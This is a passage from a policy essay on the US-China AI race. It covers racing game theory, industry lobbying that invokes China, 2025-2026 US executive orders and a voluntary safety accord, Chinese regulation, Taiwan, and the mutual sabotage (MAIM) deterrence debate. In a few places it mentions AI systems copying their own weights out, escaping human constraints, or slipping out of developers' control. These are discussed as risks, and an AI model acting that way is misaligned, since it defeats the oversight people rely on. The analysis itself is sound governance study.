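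Safety rules might even help the United States stay ahead. Californian law already requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and good protection both keeps out Chinese spies and prevents an AI from copying itself out. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five would stop a determined attack by a major state. A country could therefore spend years building a lead and lose most of it in one theft. This makes Anthropic's six-week delay look better, since part of that time was spent protecting the lead.

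Parts of Alexander's estimate are out of date. The gap between the two countries' models is now well under his figure of one to two years, and better algorithms have mattered more than he assumed. His main conclusion still holds, because rules that delay developers by a few days cannot decide a race in which the gap is several months. His estimate is therefore a good answer to people who say that safety tests would make America lose the race. But it covers only rules that hardly slow anyone down, so it does not show whether America could take the year or two that Amodei wants and still stay ahead.

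### When trying to lead adds to the danger

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a country that tries to reach AGI first makes itself less safe, even if it wins. They start by accepting most of their opponents' assumptions, including that AGI is possible soon and that it could let one country dominate the rest. They then model two states' choice as a game, changing the payoffs as their argument proceeds. The payoffs only rank the outcomes, with higher numbers being better.

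| What the states do | The case for racing | After adding the risks of a race | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |

The payoffs in the case for racing form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

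The first change is that a mutual race gets worse. Racing leaves less time for safety research at every stage. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more powerful one replaces it. Racing also makes safety tests less useful, because a test that may show a system is too dangerous to use helps only if the developer is willing to stop. Several dangers would remain even if alignment worked, such as a gradual handover of power to AI systems or the misuse of AGI by the people who control it. Laws and treaties to deal with these dangers take time, and AI cannot speed up every kind of politics.

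The second change is to the reward for racing alone, because a small lead might not bring dominance. If AI improves through many levels, a country at level 30 could perhaps dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. The rival could stay close by stealing or distilling the leader's models. An intelligence explosion might open a large gap quickly, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case no country would be dominant.

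After both changes, a state no longer gains by racing against a rival that holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but with these numbers racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their case therefore also depends on the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which American racing makes China more likely to race. They decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

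This is a strong objection to getting ahead by going faster. It is weaker against slowing a rival while also slowing down at home, which is roughly what Amodei proposes. But Chinese leaders would see the chip controls much more clearly than the American restraint. A six-week pause in pretraining at one company is easy to miss or disbelieve. To reassure China, the United States would have to slow down in a way that China could check, and it has not yet done so.

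### Who would control a superintelligence?

If the American lead grew so large that China could not catch up, and American researchers solved alignment, the United States would have a system that could overpower every other country. Whoever controlled that system might not need to listen to voters, courts or allies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this kind of misuse among the catastrophic risks of AGI, drawing partly on Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). Katzke and Futerman call a race to superintelligence self-defeating because the more power superintelligence would give the winner, the more reason rivals have to attack before it is finished, and the more dangerous it is for anyone to hold that power.

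The usual reply is that an authoritarian monopoly would be worse. A Chinese government with the same AI system could spread its methods of surveillance and censorship to other countries and might never lose power. A democracy at least starts with elections, a free press and courts, and it might choose not to interfere much with other states. Amodei and Aschenbrenner rely on this comparison, and Alexander accepts it. It is reasonable, and many people who dislike the idea of an American monopoly would still prefer it to a Chinese one.

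How far the reply justifies racing depends on how much worse a Chinese-led future would be and how much danger the United States would add by trying to prevent it. Suppose a good American-led future is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0. If the United States races, it is sure to finish first but has a 30% chance of catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.7. If it is careful, China has a 50% chance of finishing first, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% whoever wins. With these invented numbers, racing is better only if a Chinese-led future is worth less than about 0.56. If racing brought only a 15% chance of catastrophe, it would be better unless a Chinese-led future was worth at least 0.89. Two people who agree about the Chinese government could therefore still disagree about racing, because one thinks alignment is harder.

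Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China proved determined to race anyway, he would want the United States to look for ways to slow China down while American developers continued as slowly as they could without losing. Even he would then want a larger lead, because it would let American developers go more slowly without falling behind.

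## What has the rivalry done to safety policy in practice?

Lifland's plan would need an American government willing to slow its own companies down. Since 2024, officials and companies in Washington have more often cited China as a reason not to. It is much easier to show that they made this argument than that it changed what they did, because most of them had other reasons to want fewer rules.

### From a Manhattan Project to an action plan

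In November 2024, a commission proposed to Congress a national AI programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI and compared it to the Manhattan Project, as Rendall and colleagues record. Sam Altman had used the same comparison in 2017, according to Transformer, when he sought billions in public money for OpenAI by telling American intelligence officials that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

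The Trump administration also wanted to win a race, but several of its advisers did not believe that the race was to build AGI. Sriram Krishnan, who advises the White House on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, defined winning as the world using American chips and software instead of Chinese ones. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 follows this view. Its first line places the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance in AI". It proposes to remove regulatory barriers, discourage states from regulating AI, speed up data center construction and buy more AI for the government, especially the military.

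The two ideas of the race imply different safety risks. Someone who expects AGI soon has to weigh speed against the risk of losing control of it, which is much less of a concern for someone who thinks AI is mainly a product to sell abroad.

Trump had begun removing rules before the plan existed. On his first day in office, in January 2025, he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI oversight. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, and Sacks said the release proved Trump right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Given the timing, R1 can hardly have prompted the revocation, but it gave Sacks a better argument for it.

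In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China (Abiri, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). The ban did not become law.

### What companies used the argument for

The most detailed history of the China argument is *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim completed in April 2026. Lu retold much of it in Transformer, which Hashim edits. She traces the argument from 2017 onwards through newspaper advertisements, industry white papers, congressional hearings and submissions to the government. She also examines who moved between companies, think tanks and the White House, and who won contracts.

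Companies were arguing that regulation would help China get ahead well before the chip controls. In 2018, the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to run safety tests before releasing powerful models. According to the website, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

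OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan. It cited China in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. In August 2025, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

Companies and research groups have cited competition with China in support of different policies. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, cited it when they asked for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large contracts. Anthropic and several research groups worried about catastrophic risk cited it in support of chip controls. Nvidia opposed those controls on the same grounds, saying that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New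 America, called it an open secret in Washington that mentioning China helps to get almost any proposal through.

So a belief in the race does not by itself lead to weaker safety rules. It has served more as an argument that any lobbyist can use. The history shows convincingly how often companies used this argument and what they stood to gain. But because it collects cases in which somebody invoked China, it cannot show how many votes or decisions would have gone the other way without the argument. Someone quoted by Responsible Statecraft inferred from companies' use of the argument that "they are seeing it work". This is a reasonable guess, but companies may keep using an argument that doesn't work, as they do with plenty of advertising.

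### Would fewer rules help to win?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that the two countries are racing and asks whether dropping safety rules would help either of them. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would, on the grounds that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He rejects the three assumptions he thinks this belief depends on: that a faster country gets a lasting lead, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that moving fast without safeguards makes the country safer on balance.

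As evidence against a lasting lead, he cites a gap between American and Chinese models that fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Percentages on popular tests exaggerate how close the two countries are, but the gap measured in months also supports him, because it has not visibly grown since Trump began removing rules in January 2025. However, people who think the decisive period is about to begin can also see a short lead as a reason to hurry.

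His argument about how much rules slow companies down is more uneven. He says that companies report faster development under clear rules, and that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", the American and Chinese electric carmakers, which credits the standards with a lot. One of the reviews he cites found that environmental rules can encourage companies to invent cleaner technologies, but that their effects on competitiveness are generally small. Small effects are enough for his argument, and Scott Alexander's estimate that safety tests would shorten the United States' lead by a few days also supports it.

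In the third and most important part of the argument, Abiri expects weaker rules to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, and then to help small groups design, order and spread a dangerous virus. Later, governments would lose the means to control AGI. American safeguards would reduce these dangers even if China did nothing, because some of the danger comes from American models. But those safeguards would not stop anyone from misusing a Chinese open-weight model, so the benefit of acting alone shrinks as Chinese open-weight models improve.

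"Mutually Assured Deregulation" argues that the United States and China each drop safeguards because they fear the other, which makes both less safe. This deregulation is easier to document in the United States than in China.

### The order Trump called off

A draft executive order from spring 2026 shows in unusual detail how the China argument works inside the White House. In early May, the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI to test their most powerful models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from a policy of innovating without guardrails to beat China. The order would have extended the arrangement by inviting developers to give the government up to 90 days' access to a model before its release. Participation would have been voluntary, and the draft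 explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

On 21 May, the White House cancelled the signing ceremony for Trump's AI executive order about three hours before it was due to start, when some guests were already on planes. Trump told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Sacks, who had left his White House post, had phoned him that morning and reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and give China the lead (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Zuckerberg and Musk had also spoken to Trump in the hours before the cancellation. A source gave Axios a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026).

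On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It keeps the ban on compulsory licensing and limits the government's access to 30 days before a developer shares the model with other trusted partners. It does not mention China. Politico called the shorter period "the AI industry's latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

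The industry reportedly objected that the 90 days might delay products or stop companies from sharing models with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests. The Washington Times (2026) attributed the opposition to Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks, and said OpenAI had reportedly supported the order.

A 90-day review delays a model's release but not the research behind the next one, so American capabilities would stay about as far ahead of China's as before. A company that took part would mostly risk losing customers to companies that did not, and its closest competitors are American. The shorter period protects product schedules more obviously than the national lead. Sacks could answer that the lead should be measured by sales, if winning means that the world runs on American technology.

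The same administration was willing to stop an American company when it saw a specific danger. In June, it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It used export control law, which is best known from the technology war with China. It had to do so because the United States has no safety law written for AI, as Garekar (2026) notes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

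### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

When Amodei called for slower progress on 12 September 2026, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Trump responded the next day that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation might be necessary but did not say what, and he blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers "that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

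Over the following days, Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested rules that could bankrupt them. He has now given three reasons for refusing a slowdown: China would catch up, the danger is imaginary, and the people warning about it are insincere. Only the first concerns China, so if Trump believes the danger is imaginary, better relations with Beijing would not change his mind.

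House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but worried about losing the American edge over China. Sacks told the companies to slow down voluntarily if they were so frightened, and suspected them of wanting rules that would keep out newer rivals.

Even so, on 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to four layers of safety controls and audits. In October, the government task force overseeing the accord began work, told AI companies to report incidents, and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

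A meeting on 3 December produced the first deadlines. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January, and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) also lists January dates for reviews by company boards. The companies will publish plans for technical safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of the year, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN.

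The accord is voluntary and has no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). It also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model of competing companies, audits like the accord's can reduce risk by improving safety work, but they don't slow the race because each company still gains just as much from getting ahead.

The accord still goes well beyond what Trump was willing to sign in May, and he signed it while saying that America had to beat China. Rivalry evidently does not rule out safety measures. But the accord followed a series of hacking incidents involving AI agents and public appeals from industry leaders, and midterm elections were a few weeks away. It may take that much pressure to get even a modest measure adopted over the argument that America must beat China.

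Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stronger bill that month, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and AI with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. By November, according to the magazine Reason, Casar was saying that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

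Opponents had already used China against Sanders. In the spring, he appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI rules. Transformer reported that conservative critics accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

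### Military limits

The Pentagon has pressed at least one AI developer to loosen its limits on use. In early 2026, it asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk in response.

American defence officials have justified spending on military AI by pointing to China since at least 2019, and the Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That probably made the Pentagon less patient with suppliers who set conditions. But the dispute is weak evidence of the effect of rivalry with China, because one of the two restrictions concerned Americans at home, and much of the argument was about whether a supplier or the government should decide how the military uses a product.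 A few months later, the government took action against the same company because it thought the company's safeguards were too weak.

### Has rivalry held back Chinese regulation?

China has kept regulating AI despite the race. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules that cover political content as well as safety. Chinese policymakers tend to think of AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, according to Transformer, and the state regulates it much as it regulates other industries. This approach is better suited to dealing with harmful uses than with an AI that escapes control.

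That emphasis may be changing. At the White House in September 2026, Xi said AI must remain "always under human control", according to The Business Times. Earlier that day, Trump had written that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported.

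The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the problems of global AI governance. It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is not a law, and the planning agency's announcement does not specify how strict the standards will be or whether they will cover loss of control. But party officials read Qiushi to learn which ideas are acceptable, so the essay makes it safer for them to raise the subject.

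The rivalry could tighten or loosen Chinese regulation. Samm Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the US released its AI Action Plan in 2025. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. Abiri's theory predicts this effect, but a single remark is weak evidence for it.

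On the other hand, because China is behind, it has less to lose from rules that slow the development of the most advanced AI, and a good deal to gain if the United States accepts them too. Talking about human control also makes China look responsible next to an American president who calls the danger a hoax. The planning agency made its announcement 16 days before the Shenzhen summit, so diplomacy may have affected the timing. Chinese officials may still be sincere, since a government can believe in a danger and also benefit from talking about it. Overall, the rivalry has probably made life harder for some Chinese advocates of safety without stopping the government from regulating AI.

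### Rivalry or commerce?

American companies would want fewer rules and faster releases even if China had no AI industry, because they compete with one another for customers, staff and investors. A speaker on the June 2026 Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* described the race in American politics as "a rationalization of policy" and did not think it motivated most of what the government does.

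Rivalry with China cannot fully explain deregulation. Biden issued an order on AI oversight even though his officials privately told journalists they were intensely worried about China. Trump faced the same rival and revoked the order. DeepSeek's progress did, however, make the rivalry feel more urgent after January 2025.

Chip sales are a harder test of whether fear of losing the lead is the main reason the government avoids safety rules. If it were, the government should be even more reluctant to sell China advanced chips, which by Alexander's estimate would shrink the US lead far more than safety rules would. Instead, Trump agreed to H200 sales five months after the Action Plan. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the shift towards exports partly to American technology companies, which had reached the limit of what they could earn under the controls. Looser safety rules and looser chip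 rules both please large companies. However, the test is not decisive, because some officials sincerely believe that selling chips keeps China dependent, and the government tightened the rules on rented chips in November 2026.

Companies also argue against regulation on other grounds where China is a less useful argument. They relied heavily on economic arguments too when opposing the California bill, and Responsible Statecraft found the security argument especially powerful at the national level. According to Irish Tech News, researchers found 249 cases of companies influencing regulation in 100 articles about European AI legislation and three international AI summits. Claims that regulation stifles innovation, which companies can make without mentioning China, were among the most common.

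Gan estimates how much of the extra risk from racing comes from commercial competition. His model has three companies and no foreign rival. The companies race because the first to finish wins a larger prize, and because each considers only its own share of the danger it creates. Removing the competition for the prize eliminates over 90% of the extra risk if he removes it before the other cause, and 65% on average across the two orders. But Gan sets the strength of the commercial competition so that the companies race at the speed he has assumed. Ordinary impatience and indifference to others' losses supply only about a tenth of the pressure needed to reach that speed, and he attributes the rest to commercial competition. If fear of China also makes real companies hurry, his estimate would include that effect in the commercial share.

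There is therefore fairly good evidence that commerce and a dislike of regulation could have produced most of the American policy without China. We have little good evidence of how much China added, because nobody can observe the same Congress without a Chinese rival. The rivalry is most likely to have had a real effect on people who take the danger seriously. Trump calls the danger a hoax and would presumably resist strict rules anyway. Johnson wants guardrails but hesitates because of China. Amodei delayed his own company's training run but still opposes a pause, partly because he fears that an authoritarian state would get ahead.

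## Could the technology conflict lead to armed conflict?

The fear that a rival will get ahead and stay ahead is also one of the oldest explanations for war. Thucydides used it in the fifth century BC to explain why Sparta fought Athens. Rendall and colleagues think the same explanation could apply to AI.

The technology conflict has not led to armed conflict so far. If it does, the most plausible route is a crisis over Taiwan that the technology conflict makes worse. A deliberate attack by one country on the other's AI programme is much less likely at present, but researchers take the possibility seriously because the temptation to attack would grow if AI turned out to be as powerful as its developers expect.

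### Less trade to lose

A country that buys things it needs from a rival has a reason not to fight it. Export controls weaken that reason. If China learns to make its own AI chips and the United States finds other sources of rare earths, each would lose less if a war cut off trade.

Research on trade and peace gives this argument only mixed support. The political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that during the Cold War, countries that traded heavily with each other were less likely to get into armed disputes. Katherine Barbieri studied the years from 1870 to 1938 and found that very close trading partners were more likely to get into such disputes. Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers when they went to war in 1914.

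Dale Copeland, another political scientist, thinks the results are mixed because leaders care more about the trade they expect than the trade they have. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until Washington cut off the supply in the summer of 1941, and it attacked Pearl Harbor that December. On this view, the frequent reversals in American chip policy themselves do some harm, since a Chinese official cannot know whether the H200 will still be on sale next year. But chips are a less urgent need than oil, because a data center can keep using the chips it already has, while a navy uses up its fuel. The controls also cover only a small part of the trade between the two countries.

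The controls might make war less likely. Some theorists think the most dangerous moment comes when a rising country overtakes the leading one, because the leader is tempted to fight while it can still win. By slowing China, the controls may delay that moment. But they have probably set Chinese AI companies back by only some months, and national power depends on much more than AI. It is unclear whether the lost trade or the delay matters more, and neither seems large enough by itself to start or prevent a war.

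### Taiwan

China claimed Taiwan long before anyone made advanced chips there, and would probably still claim it if TSMC closed. The United States tries to deter an attack without promising to fight, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. David Abecassis uses this policy as an example of deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the dangers of superintelligence. The implicit red line is the start of a large attack, and the threatened consequences are American military intervention and severe economic damage.

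In October 2022, Gwern argued in the comments on *US restricts GPU sales to China* that the chip controls had changed Beijing's incentives regarding Taiwan. If China tried to invade the island within ten years, he wrote, historians would probably point to that week as the turning point. He argued that China now had "nothing more to lose and everything to gain from destroying TSMC", since nobody else could then have its chips either.

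This claim was too strong even at the time. The controls covered only advanced chips, and China kept buying large numbers of ordinary ones from Taiwan. China also still depends on Taiwan for AI, because TSMC's factories make most of the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy legally, smuggle or rent abroad. Even if China captured those factories, it could not expect to run them without the foreign engineers who maintain the machines.

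Others argue that chips protect Taiwan, an idea often called the "silicon shield". An attack would wreck an industry that China's own economy needs, and the United States has a strong reason to defend the source of its best chips. But both deterrents are weakening. China has less to lose with every chip that SMIC makes for Huawei, and the CHIPS Act is meant to reduce the potential loss to the United States.

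Gwern's argument works better for relative losses. American companies use far more advanced chips than Chinese companies do, so the destruction of TSMC would set American AI back further. A government that cared above all about not losing a race to superintelligence might find this attractive, but it would have to accept an economic disaster and perhaps a war with the United States. There is no good public evidence that Beijing puts the race first. The November 2026 rule on rented chips moves China back towards the position Gwern described, while the H200 sales move it away.

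William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in February 2023 that Xi had told his armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade. In a survey that CSIS published in early 2024, most of the American and Taiwanese experts thought China was able to blockade the island, but only a minority thought it was able to invade. The experts were judging what China was able to do, and their answers are nearly three years old. They suggest that a confrontation would be more likely to begin with a blockade than with an invasion. A blockade would leave more time to back down, but also more chances for an accident.

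Rendall and colleagues worry that an AI race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to escalate into war, though they do not expect AI to cause such a crisis by itself. Their concern seems right, because if both governments believed that advanced AI would decide the balance of power, each would find it harder to back down over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's best AI chips.

### Why a government might attack first

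Political scientists attribute many preventive attacks to countries' inability to make promises their rivals can trust. Suppose two countries are dividing influence worth 100 points. Each has an even chance of winning a war for all of it, but would lose 20 points to the damage, win or lose. War is then worth an average of 30 points to each (50 minus 20), so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 30.

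Now suppose one of the two countries will soon have an AI that could win any war. It would gladly promise the other country 40 points in return for not attacking today. But once it has the AI, nothing can make it keep the promise. If the weaker country expects to end up with nothing, it does better by attacking now.

Nuclear weapons change the result. If each side would lose 60 points in a war, fighting is worth minus 10, and the weaker country is better off accepting the loss of all its influence. It would still attack if it expected the winner to destroy it afterwards and valued that outcome at, say, minus 50. The risk of war therefore depends a good deal on what Chinese leaders think the United States would do with overwhelming power, or what American leaders think China would do with it.

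In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney suggests that the United States could try to make a lasting promise not to use AI to overthrow foreign governments. It could train its AI never to help with such an attempt, and to block any effort to build a new AI without this safeguard. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit on itself. China would also need some way to check that the training had worked, which even the developers might find difficult.

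*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the rise of the Soviet Union, and how American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, although neither target had nuclear weapons at the time. That makes an attack on a nuclear-armed country over its AI seem even less likely.

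Burdette and Demelash treat the question most fully in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper for the RAND think tank. They ask whether AGI could tempt states to go to war to secure its advantages or deny them to a rival. Anthropic co-founder Clark answered "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI" in *Import AI 430* (2025).

Few leaders currently seem to believe strongly enough in the importance of advanced AI to fight over it, and training a model looks like ordinary business. Rendall and colleagues, citing Burdette and Demelash among others, find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that seems harmless. An attack also might not end the rival's AI programme.

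According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to act especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or how close the danger is. Rendall and colleagues think this caution could fail in an emergency. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to prevent a shift in the balance of power. A government might take such a risk again if it could see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

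Clark concludes from this that teaching officials how powerful AI might become could lead them to take its dangers seriously, but could also give them a reason to attack. He notes that most people would think it crazy to keep this from policymakers, but he does not think that settles whether to tell them. The Qiushi essay of November 2026 illustrates the problem, because the intelligence explosion it warned about is also the event most likely to persuade a frightened government to act.

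### The case for mutual sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang think this fear could keep the peace. They argue that a country has reason to stop a rival's bid for superintelligence whether or not the bid would succeed, because the rival could either lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else.

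"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that governments will sabotage any rival AI project that comes too close to achieving dominance, and that the threat of sabotage will lead governments to hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The possible actions escalate from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers, and wider hostilities, though the paper says physical attacks on data centers would probably be unnecessary.

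Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because China could watch the site by satellite and would have no reason to wait for the project to succeed before acting against it. They want the standoff to delay superintelligence while the two countries find ways to inspect each other's projects, but they do not want it to last for decades.

They say this situation already exists and that governments should work to maintain it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that this mixes a prediction with a recommendation, and they test only the prediction. The threat can deter only if rivals can see each other's progress, disrupt it, and keep the disruption from growing into a larger war.

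### Can rivals see each other's progress?

An AI project becomes dangerous gradually, which makes the danger harder to recognise than a missile launch. Hendrycks proposes a red line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems develop their successors without people. He thinks this research would take months to produce a superintelligence and that a rival would notice it in time.

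MIRI's Abecassis replies that it could go too fast, and that a line drawn there leaves almost no room for error. Drawing the line earlier is also hard, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too. Developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and they keep finding ways to improve it after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside.

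A country could also approach the line in steps so small that no single step seemed worth a war. Something like this may already be happening. Trump and Xi met twice in the ten weeks after Amodei's September 2026 warning about faster progress, and the summits produced promises of guardrails rather than threats against data centers.

A red line can deter even when it is unclear. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia does not know exactly what would make NATO shoot one down, but it is more careful than it would be if it knew NATO never would. Mild sabotage could also warn a rival that its project had gone too far. If AI improves too suddenly, the rival learns of the danger too late. If it improves slowly enough, nobody gets a decisive lead, so there is nothing to prevent. Delaney thinks improvement over months to years would leave time to respond.

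Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think governments could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot see, so it would need the inspections before it could make the threat. It could instead threaten other things the rival values, but that would be closer to blackmail than to arms control.

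### Can sabotage stop a project?

Hendrycks and colleagues think it is currently almost impossible to defend a large AI project against a determined state. Moving the project underground could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, but spies or disloyal staff could still get in.

Their critics mostly accept that attackers could do damage but doubt it would be enough. Developers can restart from saved versions of their work. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In exercises where people play the American and Chinese governments, Abecassis has often seen the two sides sabotage each other, which slowed AI development but never stopped it. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country can rebuild a data center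 or move the work elsewhere.

Mazarr, who studies strategy at RAND, says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A smaller attack on the few largest sites would be easier, but the country attacked could carry on with whatever remained.

A delay can be enough, however, if the lead is short. American models are perhaps three to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, so an attack that delayed American development by six months could remove most or all of that lead without destroying anything permanently. This would not work if an intelligence explosion had already turned a lead of a few months into a huge difference in capability.

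China might achieve the same result by stealing the leading model. In reply to Wildeford and Delaney, a defender of MAIM argued that the threat to a country comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's, so theft is arguably a form of sabotage because it closes the gap. Theft is also much less likely to start a war than an attack on a building, though a country with fewer chips than its rival would have less computing power to run the stolen model.

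MAIM conflicts with the usual advice that American companies need much better security. Delaney observes that anyone who wants MAIM to work should not want companies to reach the highest level of security, because rivals would then see less of what the companies are doing and might turn from cyberattacks to physical attacks.

### Can the attacker limit the war?

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several ways to limit escalation. Governments would tell each other in advance which projects they considered intolerable and how they might respond. They would build large data centers far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. AI systems might one day inspect a rival's data center and report only whether it was following the rules, without revealing its secrets.

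These measures would require extensive cooperation between countries preparing to sabotage each other. They also leave the victim of sabotage free to choose its response. According to Wildeford and Delaney, a 2018 review of American nuclear policy said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might accept the risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear retaliation. If American leaders expected China to back down, its threat of sabotage would not deter them.

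Political scientists distinguish deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that an action will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm that would outweigh the gains even if the action succeeds. MAIM starts as deterrence by denial. But if sabotage only delays a project, a country that thinks its survival is at stake may accept the delay. Abecassis concludes that the attacker would then have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would be more likely to lead to a general war.

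Secrecy adds to the danger. A government that wants to deter has to make its threats known, but it also wants to hide its methods so that they keep working. AI training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, and in a tense period a government might mistake a failed training run for an attack.

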